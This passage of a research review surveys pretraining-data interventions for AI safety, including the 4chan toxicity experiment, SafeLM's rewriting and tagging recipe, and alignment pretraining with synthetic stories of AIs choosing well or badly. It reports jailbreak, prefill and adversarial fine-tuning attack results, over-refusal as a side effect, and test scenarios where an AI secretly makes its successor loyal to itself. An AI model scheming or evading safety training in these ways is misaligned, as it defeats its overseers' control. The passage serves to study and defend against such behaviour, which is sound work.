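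Meta made a similar choice with its open-weight model *Llama 2* (2023), leaving toxic text in the pretraining data. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic. Meta wanted the model to be useful for detecting hate speech and was worried that heavy filtering would remove some demographic groups from the data. It also reported that models pretrained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples in safety training. The base models were no less toxic than their rivals, and the 13-billion-parameter version produced more toxic text than its predecessor, 26.1% against 23.1% on the Toxigen benchmark. Meta warned users not to deploy the base models without further safety training.

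### Why a rare concept may be hard to steer

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers both an explanation for why toxic data might help with control and the most direct test of that explanation. It starts from the idea that a neural network represents a feature, such as whether a text is abusive, as a direction in its internal activity. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Pushing the network along one direction therefore also moves it along others.

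Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where each *v* is a feature's direction, scaled to length one. The product of two such directions is their cosine similarity, so entanglement is the largest absolute cosine similarity between one feature and any other. It ranges from 0, when a feature is at right angles to all the rest, to 1, when it lies along the same line as another. The absolute value matters because two opposite directions are just as hard to adjust separately as two identical ones.

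Three features in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5 if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If two of them are instead 10 degrees apart and the third is roughly at right angles to both, the third feature's entanglement drops to about 0.09, while that of the other two rises to 0.98. A developer could then adjust the third feature with little effect on the others. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a feature becomes less entangled when it appears more often in the training data.

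They tested this in a toy network with a four-dimensional internal state. The training data came from three artificial sources, each cycling through the same four symbols by its own rule. The network therefore had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, and in any arrangement at least one feature must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. They made one source rare, varied its share of the data, and trained ten networks on each mixture. As that share grew, the entanglement of the rare source's features fell sharply toward the other features' average of about 0.8.

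By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction it shares with more common concepts, so suppressing toxicity would damage those concepts too. An entanglement of 0.8 is still high, though. The toy result suggests that extra data can make a rare feature about as distinct as the others, but not independent of them.

### The 4chan experiment

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. Every training set contained the same amount of clean text from C4. The team added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, so that they made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. The training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the team trained two models on each mixture. Because the team added toxic text without removing any clean text, lost data can't explain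 the results, though it might explain those of the filtering experiments. General ability hardly changed across the mixtures.

Recognition improved steadily with more 4chan text. To see why, the team trained a probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The probes were simple classifiers for telling toxic from harmless text using only the model's internal activity. With 25% toxic data, they were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more heads had very accurate probes. This fits the toy result, but probe accuracy doesn't measure entanglement. That would require the directions of all the other features, and nobody has a full list of those for a real language model.

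The team then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly through inference-time intervention, a form of steering that changes a model's activity as it generates text. At every step, the team shifted the activity of the 30 attention heads with the most accurate probes away from toxicity. A stronger shift removes more toxicity but does more damage to the model's language. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic data. The team measured toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of 3,000 prompts, and loss on ordinary web text.

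| Training data | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

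Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model on both tests, at almost the same loss.

Comparing the two models at the same steering setting is misleading, however, because that setting degraded the toxic-data model more. Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model. This means the toxic-data model went from being as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely options to as if it were choosing among 25, while the clean model went from 13 to 18.

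It is fairer to compare the toxic-data model under medium steering (loss 2.85) with the clean model under strong steering (2.88), because their losses are similar. The toxic-data model still scores less than half as much on Toxigen, but it does slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts, 14.28 against 13.33. The team trained its probes on Toxigen texts, which may partly explain why the benefit depends on the test at this level of loss.

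Telling the models to be respectful gives a cleaner comparison, since both then had the same loss, 2.62. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the instruction barely changed the clean-data model's score, which went from 31.15 to 31.00, but it lowered the toxic-data model's score from 46.08 to 24.84. The two ended up closer on Toxigen, at 32.12 for the clean-data model and 29.07 for the toxic-data model.

Li and colleagues also applied standard post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on general collections of instructions and preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers.

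| Toxigen score by share of toxic data | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 38.40 | 37.62 | 37.45 | 38.20 |
| After preference optimisation | 38.86 | 33.91 | 27.45 | 26.88 | 29.34 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the models were almost level, so the toxic data had done little good and, by that point, little harm. Preference optimisation produced a large gap between the model trained on clean data, which scored 38.86, and the one trained with 10% toxic data, which scored 27.45. The clean model had barely improved from its starting score of 41.40. This is perhaps the strongest result in the paper, because preference optimisation is a normal part of making an assistant and the increase in loss was tiny. A model may need to learn the difference between abusive and civil answers before a preference for civil ones can have much effect.

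The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. The team ran an attack that uses access to a model's parameters to search for text that makes the model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests to the clean model and 82% of requests to the toxic-data model. Strong steering cut these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the steered models is 15 out of 200 requests, which could easily be chance. Strong steering also damaged the toxic-data model's language more, and a model that writes less coherently may fail to comply for that reason alone.

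### How far the result carries

Li and colleagues' models were tiny by current standards and were trained on less than half a percent as much text as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Greater scale could raise or lower the benefit of adding toxic text. A larger model has more dimensions, so it may have room to represent toxicity even when examples are rare, which would lower the benefit. But it also learns more concepts, which take up some of that room.

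Research on quality filters gives one reason not to extrapolate from small models. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl. On their smallest sample, the tiniest models did better with most of the standard filters, but models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did best with no filter. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the team had randomly shuffled. The experiments measured prediction loss, not toxicity. They weaken the argument that bad text necessarily wastes a large model's capacity, but a model that predicts abuse well may also produce it. Mohri and colleagues also estimate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter might become the best choice only at around 10³⁰ operations, some 40 million times what O'Brien and colleagues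 used to train each of their models.

All the toxic text in the 4chan experiment came from one forum with its own slang and habits. A model might learn to recognise 4chan as a style of writing, and steering might work by moving it away from that style. Abuse scattered across news comments, novels and private blogs could be harder to isolate. A control that added the same amount of harmless text from another informal forum would show how much of the benefit comes from toxicity itself.

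The results also rely heavily on one automatic toxicity classifier, Perspective. Li and colleagues used it to score what their models wrote, and Longpre and colleagues used it both to filter the training data and to score the results. A filter tends to look effective when the same tool is used to evaluate it. Perspective labels some neutral text as toxic, including text in minority dialects, so a lower score doesn't always mean less abuse.

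The best proportion of toxic text probably won't be the same for other models. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that. After preference optimisation, the Toxigen score was lowest at 15%. Li and colleagues tell developers to find the right amount by experiment. Mendu and colleagues' figures for ordinary web text suggest that filtering usually reduces the toxic share from about 3% to nearly zero. The closest comparison in the 4chan experiment is between 0% and 5%. Adding that 5% lowered the Toxigen score after preference optimisation by five points, less than half the headline improvement.

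Even the clean model had probably seen some abuse, since no filter for C4 catches everything. The experiment therefore compares models trained on a little toxic text with models trained on a lot, and is weaker evidence about a model that has never seen any. The models pretrained only on safe text in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* come closer to having seen none.

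### Evidence from other experiments

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the 4chan experiment, either at larger scale or with another source of toxic text. The nearest support comes from models that Maini and colleagues trained on data filtered for harmful content. After safety training, these were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues attacked several of Maini's models with fine-tuning and found that the filtered ones were not consistently more resistant, whereas filtering biology text had made their own models more resistant. They suggested from this contrast that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) interprets its results on text about AI in a similar way. Models trained on text about AI systems choosing well in high-stakes situations had better tendencies than models trained without any text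 about such situations.

*No Safe Dose* gives mixed evidence from image generators. As the share of unsafe training images rose from zero to 9.6%, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 26.4% on prompts designed to elicit them. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data, so a developer who tested only normal use would have missed the effect. But the model trained without unsafe images also declined the most in the fine-tuning test described earlier, as one would expect if clean pretraining leaves a model easier to disturb. The study did not test whether exposure to unsafe images made the generators easier to steer.

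Other experiments favour removing the toxicity. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used small models trained on a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences significantly reduced social bias and slightly harmed performance. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic text caused part of the bias. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) cleaned the text before training and reported much lower toxicity with a negligible effect on other tasks.

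*IF-GUIDE* (2025) comes closest to challenging the argument directly, because it compares intervention during training with correction afterwards. It estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic output, then trains the model to suppress the worst ones. This cut toxicity up to tenfold compared with an untreated model, and up to threefold compared with methods such as preference optimisation. The finding is hard to reconcile with a general rule that developers should train a model on toxic text and correct its behaviour later. It may still be compatible with Li and colleagues' result, since a model trained to avoid particular tokens is still exposed to them and could learn what toxicity looks like.

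Fine-tuning may also give a model a cleaner internal representation of toxicity without toxic pretraining data. *CausalDetox* (2026) fine-tuned 18 attention heads in a finished 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to separate toxicity from other concepts. The model's toxicity score on Toxigen fell from 0.25 to 0.22, and steering lowered it to 0.17, with little damage to the quality of its language. If this works as well as adding toxic text to pretraining, a developer could keep abuse out of pretraining and introduce a small, labelled sample later.

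This choice matters most for open-weight models. Li and colleagues showed that toxicity was easier to suppress in models trained on more toxic text, but they did not test whether the suppression survives further fine-tuning. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can also leave the steering out, which raises the Toxigen score of the model trained with 10% toxic data from 16.25 or less to 49.50. A company that keeps its weights private controls the steering, so keeping toxic text benefits it more and carries less risk.

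## The case for rewriting and labelling harmful text

Training a model on toxic text makes it better at recognising abuse but also more likely to produce it. Some researchers try to get the first effect without the second by labelling or rewriting harmful text so that the model learns what kind of text it is.

### Labelling sentences as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a labelling method called conditional training. They split each training document into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments. They put a "good" marker before every sentence that passed a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. They then trained the model as usual, so it learned which sentences tend to follow each marker. To generate text, they gave the trained model the good marker and let it continue.

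Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple account of why such labels help. Suppose text comes in several kinds *f*, such as civil and abusive. A model without labels has to guess the kind from the context:

*p*(next word | context) = Σ *p*(next word | context, *f*) × *p*(*f* | context), summed over all *f*.

Whoever writes the context can therefore shift the model's guess about what kind of text it is reading. For example, a rude opening might make the model 70% sure that the text is abusive. If an insult comes next 20% of the time in abusive text and 1% of the time in civil text, the model will produce the insult with a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 14%. A label that makes the model certain the text is civil lowers this to 1%.

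Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens each. Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the models' unprompted writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The team also tried to stop models from revealing personal data and to make them follow Python's style guide.

The team also tested filtering, discarding low-scoring documents and repeating the others to make up the lost tokens. Filtering was always the best or second best of the five methods at preventing unwanted text, and it beat conditional training on code style. Its effect on general ability is harder to judge. For personal data and code style, filtering moved the models' predictions further from those of GPT-3, the team's main yardstick for general ability, than any other method did. But on a test of writing working code, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training,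 and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training did about as well as ordinary training on language tests and worse on code.

The team then compared a model trained on labelled text from the start with ordinary models switched to labelled text after half or nine tenths of their training. On personal data, the model with labels throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), against 0.0018 for labels in the second half and 0.0023 for labels in the last tenth. An automated attacker needed ten rounds of improving its prompts to get the model with labels throughout to leak as much as a late-labelled model did after one.

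This result doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, because the model with labels throughout was also trained on two to ten times as much labelled text. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on how much feedback a model receives. That still favours pretraining in practice, since it can include far more labelled text than post-training can.

Conditional training didn't make the models safe against a determined user. The attacker's success kept rising through all ten rounds with no sign of levelling off. Like Longpre and colleagues, the team graded the output with the same classifier it had used on the training data. A model that has learned what kind of text follows the bad marker can produce that text on request, so the protection depends on who chooses the marker.

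Castillo and colleagues address two other weaknesses. A developer who trains with only good and bad labels has to decide what counts as good before training, and start again if they change their mind. Their three-billion-parameter model instead learns 844 controls for the meaning of upcoming text, extracted from the internal activity of a Google Gemma model. A developer can turn each control up or down after training. The controls also enter through a separate channel that the text can influence only indirectly, so a hostile prompt can't directly overwrite them. Steering still worked against optimised prompts that defeated it in comparable models. However, the attackers could manipulate only the model's input, and someone with the weights could set the controls as they liked.

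### The Safety Pretraining recipe

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues combined labels with several kinds of rewriting. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, released as SafeLM, using the design and data sources of SmolLM2, an earlier model from Hugging Face.

They first gave each web page a safety score from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). A language model following written instructions and a small classifier trained on labelled examples each scored the page, and the team kept the higher score so that they would miss less of the harmful text. Language models made some odd mistakes at this task. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team rejected as a scorer, gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

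The team used the same Llama model to write the replacement text. For pages with scores of 1 to 3, the model rewrote the content in one of a dozen formats, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture, and explained why the subject was sensitive. The resulting collection, called SafeWeb, holds more than 100 billion tokens.

The team turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses, explains why and sometimes offers an alternative. It often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse only in one format. It then turned these conversations into articles that teach the same moral lesson, because people also learn ethics from ordinary reading.

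The last component was a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content". The team inserted it at random positions in harmful passages, where it made up 5% of the length, and never in safe text. The model learns to predict the tag, and a decoding method called SafeBeam uses those predictions. As the model generates several candidate continuations, SafeBeam checks how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half with the highest likelihood of the tag and keeps the most probable of the remaining continuations.

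### What each component contributed

After the same post-training, which included examples of refusal, every model refused almost every harmful request. The differences appeared after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, and the attack success rates below come from that stage. The last column gives the average score on nine tests of general ability, where the team reported it.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | General ability |
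|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal conversations | 25.1% | not reported |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus tags and SafeBeam | about 8.4% | not reported |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, though only by five percentage points. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the filter was extremely strict. It removed everything that scored 1 or more, probably including a good deal of history and news. A filter that removed only the worst pages might have had a different effect.

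This finding is compatible with Korbak and colleagues' success with filtering, because a model that rarely produces toxic text on its own can still comply with harmful requests. Korbak's team mostly counted how often a model produced such text, while Maini's counted how often an assistant complied with such requests.

In Maini and colleagues' results, rewritten pages lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 points, refusal conversations by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1, although the paper credits moral education with the largest gain. The tags and SafeBeam together lowered the rate by another 11.6 points. That gain depends on SafeBeam, a decoding method that users of an open-weight model can leave out, just as they can leave out steering.

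Before any post-training, the team also gave the base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The ordinary model complied 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%. Post-training therefore hid this difference, and mathematics training brought it back.

It is less clear that the tags have to be in pretraining. Maini and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 8% with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags introduced only in post-training. But the 8% matches their result for the complete recipe, which includes rewritten text, while the 30% model had ordinary pretraining without it. Some of the gap probably comes from the rewriting.

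It is also unclear why the refusal conversations help. They closely resemble the data that developers normally use in post-training, so their benefit may come from the model practising refusal many more times. The experiment has no comparison in which post-training contains the same number of refusals.

The recipe had little effect on average ability, but the models scored too low for the tests to detect much. Even the unfiltered model scored only 27.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. On the mathematics problems, the unfiltered model solved 7.0% and the model trained with rewriting, refusals and moral education solved 4.7%.

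Another possible drawback is over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests. The safety-pretrained models were at least as helpful as the ordinary model on 300 harmless prompts written to sound alarming, but Maini and colleagues acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction. Later experiments by an overlapping team suggest that SafeBeam may be part of the reason. Models that were given the safety data earlier refused slightly more harmless requests with SafeBeam and slightly fewer without it.

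### What a rewrite keeps and loses

One of the team's examples starts from a web page about a postcard. According to the caption, the postcard shows the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with two of the Black victims still hanging and a third on the ground. The caption adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rest of the page is website clutter, such as an invitation to leave a comment.

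In the rewrite, a child who has seen the postcard asks a parent about the people hanging from trees. The parent calls lynching a painful part of the country's history, connects it with racism and says that everyone deserves kindness. A model trained on this is unlikely to learn that the picture is an amusing curiosity. The rewrite also adds a cause and a moral judgement that the caption lacked.

But the published part of the conversation leaves out the place, the year, the number of victims and the fact that they were Black. It also leaves out the souvenir trade, perhaps the most revealing detail because it shows how openly people approved of the killings. The conversation adds trees, though nothing in the caption indicates what the men were hanging from. And the parent attributes the violence partly to a lack of respect for people "who are different from us", which implicitly places the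 victims outside the family's own group.

The original caption was factual and not hateful. One added sentence could have supplied the condemnation while keeping every fact. A better prompt might fix this, but a team producing 100 billion tokens can read only a tiny sample of them. Rewriting also gives the developer more influence over values than deletion does, because the text the model writes as a replacement determines what the lesson is and whom it addresses.

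It is unclear whether a model loses much factual knowledge when harmful pages are rewritten. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Maini and colleagues' model trained with rewritten pages scored 33.0%, compared with 35.2% for the unfiltered model and 34.6% for the one trained only on safe pages. But in a later experiment with the same rewriting method, a model trained with the safety data from the start scored 12.7%, about twice as high as one trained only on safe pages. Neither experiment specifically tested knowledge of the history that the rewrites cover.

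### When to introduce the safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues ran that later experiment for *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model received the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the start. Two others trained only on safe pages until these were added, after 20% of training for one and 60% for the other. A fourth model trained on safe pages throughout.

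The best starting point depended on how the model was used:

| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreak text | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe base model. This supports Maini and colleagues' result but isn't independent evidence, because several people worked on both papers. The later experiment shows that training on safe pages alone was worse than training on safe pages plus the safety data. It didn't test whether filtering was worse than not filtering, because it had no model trained on unfiltered text.

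Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply after it has learned basic language and facts. SafeBeam, by contrast, depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and that link benefits from as much training as possible. In support of this, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity separated safe from harmful text best when the tags had been present from the start of training.

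Starting later also means seeing less safety data, so the experiment varied two things together. The team replies that models with more of this data weren't consistently safer, which suggests that timing matters too. That is reasonable, but the experiment tested only three starting points, and its error bars for attack success reflect repeated sampling from the models. Training each model several times would show whether starting at 20% is really better than starting at 0%.

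### Outside tests of SafeLM

Other researchers have also found that SafeLM's safety is durable under benign fine-tuning. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, gave SafeLM and the public SmolLM2 the same safety post-training, then fine-tuned both on mathematics. SafeLM stayed largely safe, while SmolLM2 became much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

SafeLM was also much less capable than a model built from SmolLM2. It averaged 27.4% on three tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, while the other model averaged 48.2%. The safety data may not have caused this gap, since Maini and colleagues found almost no loss of capability when they compared models trained with the same setup. The public SmolLM2 may have had more or better training.

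Shang and colleagues also transferred SafeLM's safety to a SmolLM2 model. The SmolLM2 model answered safety prompts, and the team trained it to match SafeLM's next-token predictions on those answers. Later training on mathematics raised its attack success rate by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 for a model with ordinary safety post-training. The method also worked on larger Llama models. Developers may therefore not need to build this kind of safety into every model from the start, although the model it is transferred from must still be pretrained for it.

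In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and the success rate of attacks on it rose above 75%. The rate stayed above 60% even with SafeBeam. SafeLM was also easy to attack without changing its weights, by optimising the prompt or writing the first words of its answer.

To find out why cleaner data might not be enough, the same team built an artificial world in which drugs lead to outcomes such as fever relief or heart failure. Stating that a certain drug causes heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but answering someone who asks which drug would cause it counts as harmful. The team trained small models on different versions of the data from this world and taught them all to refuse harmful questions.

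Filtering out every harmful statement left the drugs' side effects in the training data, and the models learned to work backwards from them to the drugs. Attacks succeeded 31% of the time when the attacker wrote the start of the model's answer, and 43% of the time after benign fine-tuning. When the harmful statements were instead rewritten with warnings, attacks succeeded more often, at 43% and 62%. This isn't surprising, since a warning that names the drug still teaches the model which drug to give as an answer. Removing the side effects as well brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

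The models had only 135 million parameters and the world had very simple rules, so the percentages are weak evidence about real systems. But the underlying problem is real. When harmful and useful answers draw on the same facts, a curator can't remove one without damaging the other, while rewriting preserves both.

Li, Tang and colleagues propose better labels instead. They criticise SafeLM's tags for appearing at random positions, sometimes before the harmful words they should mark. Their method splits the text into passages of up to about 100 words and adds a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each one. The document ends after an unsafe label, so the model learns to check its own writing and stop.

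The experiments used 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Models trained on the verdicts in both pretraining and post-training caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for models trained on them only in post-training, and they kept checking themselves for longer under adversarial fine-tuning. When the developer controlled how the model was fine-tuned and used, the attack success rate was zero after benign fine-tuning and 7% after adversarial fine-tuning. Without that control, as when an attacker has the weights, the rates rose to 20.75% and 79.5%, so even these more careful labels offered little protection.

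### Whether filtering works differently for knowledge and behaviour

In their retest, O'Brien and colleagues compared two of Maini's models, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They did not test the full recipe with rewriting and tags, so their result applies only to filtering.

They fine-tuned both models for about 1,200 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other, and it was considerably more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains several examples of an assistant complying. Circuit breaking, the post-training method that had failed quickly in the biology experiment, worked well here.

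The team hypothesises, based on the contrast with the biology results, that filtering durably removes precise knowledge but not propensities. A model learns knowledge such as a laboratory method from a small number of documents, but it can pick up rudeness, or willingness to attempt a harmful request, from almost any text. If that is right, the claim that models must see bad behaviour to resist it would apply to propensities but not to knowledge.

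The hypothesis concerns lasting effects. Filtering can clearly change behaviour in the short run, since it reduced toxic output in Korbak's and Longpre's experiments. Some evidence about a different propensity also fits the hypothesis. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing discussion of AI from the data added only marginally to the benefit of including positive examples, and this extra benefit shrank after post-training.

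But the main comparison is between two separate projects. The biology models were four times as large as the retested ones, were trained on different data with different filters, and faced different attacks. Any of these differences could explain part of the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that results from such small models may not carry over to large ones.

A fairer test would train several models on versions of one corpus, filtering a technical subject from one version and a kind of behaviour from another, with similar amounts removed. Researchers would measure how much fine-tuning each filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one. The hypothesis predicts a large difference for the technical subject and almost none for the behaviour. It would be wrong about propensities if a model trained without abusive text needed many times more fine-tuning than an unfiltered one to become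 equally abusive.

That account would be wrong about knowledge if filtered facts came back after training on text that doesn't contain them, and two results point in that direction. Protein models recovered part of their missing ability with viruses from measurements of non-viral proteins, and the models in the artificial drug world worked out harmful answers from side effects. In both cases the remaining data contained strong clues to what the filter had removed. The more useful distinction may therefore be between material a model can infer from the remaining data and material it can't. Models could probably infer most propensities, because ordinary text is full of examples of people being rude or doing as they're asked, but they could also infer some dangerous knowledge.

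## The case for adding examples of well-behaved AI

If a model can pick up bad behaviour from almost any text, adding good examples may work better than filtering out bad ones. Researchers have studied this most closely for one narrow category, writing about AI systems.

### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

If the opening of a text identifies the speaker as an AI assistant, a base model has to predict what an AI assistant would do. Its training data contains a lot of writing about AI, including fiction about murderous computers and technical work on how a future system might deceive its developers or resist shutdown. Turner (2025) warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a model trained to predict such text may come to behave as the text describes. If so, people who write about the dangers of AI may be adding to the problem, because their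 warnings become training data too.

Others had similar ideas before Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus described language models as simulators of characters. Essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and by nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer, also influenced the experiments that followed.

The hypothesis concerns a base model's alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour it predicts for an AI assistant before post-training. Suppose a model predicts that half of all AI characters are schemers, and that schemers take a harmful option 80% of the time and other AIs take it 10% of the time. When asked to play an AI whose character is unspecified, the model will take the harmful option 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45% of the time. If new training text leads it to predict that AI assistants are almost never schemers, the rate falls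 towards 10%, although its predictions of what a schemer would do stay the same.

Two small results suggest that models connect what they read about AIs with how they act. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of documents favouring animal welfare. One set also stated that AI assistants naturally care about animals, and the model trained on it gave noticeably more compassionate answers. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, placed Claude Sonnet 4 in a story where it could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name. Anthropic's safety training had apparently attached good behaviour to the Claude character more than to AIs in general.

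Whether ordinary web text does much harm is a separate question. In *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article on the news site Transformer, Turner said self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical". The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has published a post explaining why it isn't worried. When a reader suggested fine-tuning a small model on gloomy documents about AI, Turner replied that similar evidence already existed. He wanted to know whether the effect would stay strong with such text scattered through the pretraining data.

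### Four models with different reading

Geodesic Research, a safety organisation in Cambridge, England, ran that test for *Alignment Pretraining*. The team compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about as much text as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The baseline was the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model with new midtraining. The other three differed from it only in the text about AI in their training data.

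For one model, the team removed as much text about AI as it could. Its blocklist flagged any document that mentioned a term such as OpenAI or HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". The list was deliberately far too broad and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a podcast transcript in which the host mostly promoted a course on professional networking.

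The other two models were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens. These were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, film summaries and so on. In each document an AI faced a high-stakes choice, and it behaved well in one version and badly in the other. Both versions explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The team measured the results with 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In a typical question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each version per question. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the team wrote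 no documents for them.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models had a prompt telling them that they were a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Text about AI in the training data | Base model, linked questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, linked questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
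| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI. The team's explanation is that the filtered model saw hardly any examples of AIs facing such choices, whereas the added documents often showed an AI considering the harmful option and turning it down. These documents made up only 1% of the training text. That may be enough because so little of the web describes an AI in this kind of situation that the documents could have been most of what the model read on the subject.

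The evidence that ordinary text about AI causes harm is weaker. The baseline's score of 45% is close to the 50% a model would get by picking answers at random. The baseline was also the most likely to choose an answer for its position, and averaging over both answer orders pulls such a model's score towards 50%, so some of the gap between 45% and 31% may come from trouble with the question format. The misaligned documents also made no difference on the held-out questions. Neither objection applies to the aligned documents, which brought the rate far below chance on both sets of questions.

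Even so, the team does not recommend filtering out text that discusses AI. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one team member said that models trained without such text would reason much worse about AI and so be less useful for alignment research.

### What lasted after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, with more than two million example conversations and over a quarter of a million preference pairs. The aligned model kept its advantage, at 9% against 34% for the baseline, though this is the mildest test of whether the advantage lasts.

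Post-training did not improve the aligned model's score, and without the assistant prompt its rate rose to 13%. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which dealt mostly with toxic language and harmful requests from users, and the questions, which dealt with deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The baseline might have caught up if its post-training had covered those subjects.

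Results from other models are consistent with this. Olmo 2, an open model of similar size finished before these documents existed, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time on the linked questions and 4% on the held-out ones. It was also much more capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, but it does show that a developer can reach a low score on this test without adding such documents.

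The strangest result in the table is that the model with misaligned examples ended up better than the baseline, at 21% against 34%. The team suggests that a model that has read a lot about misbehaviour may be easier to train out of it, as Li and colleagues found for toxic text. Timing seems to matter, however, because the pattern reversed when the team added the documents late:

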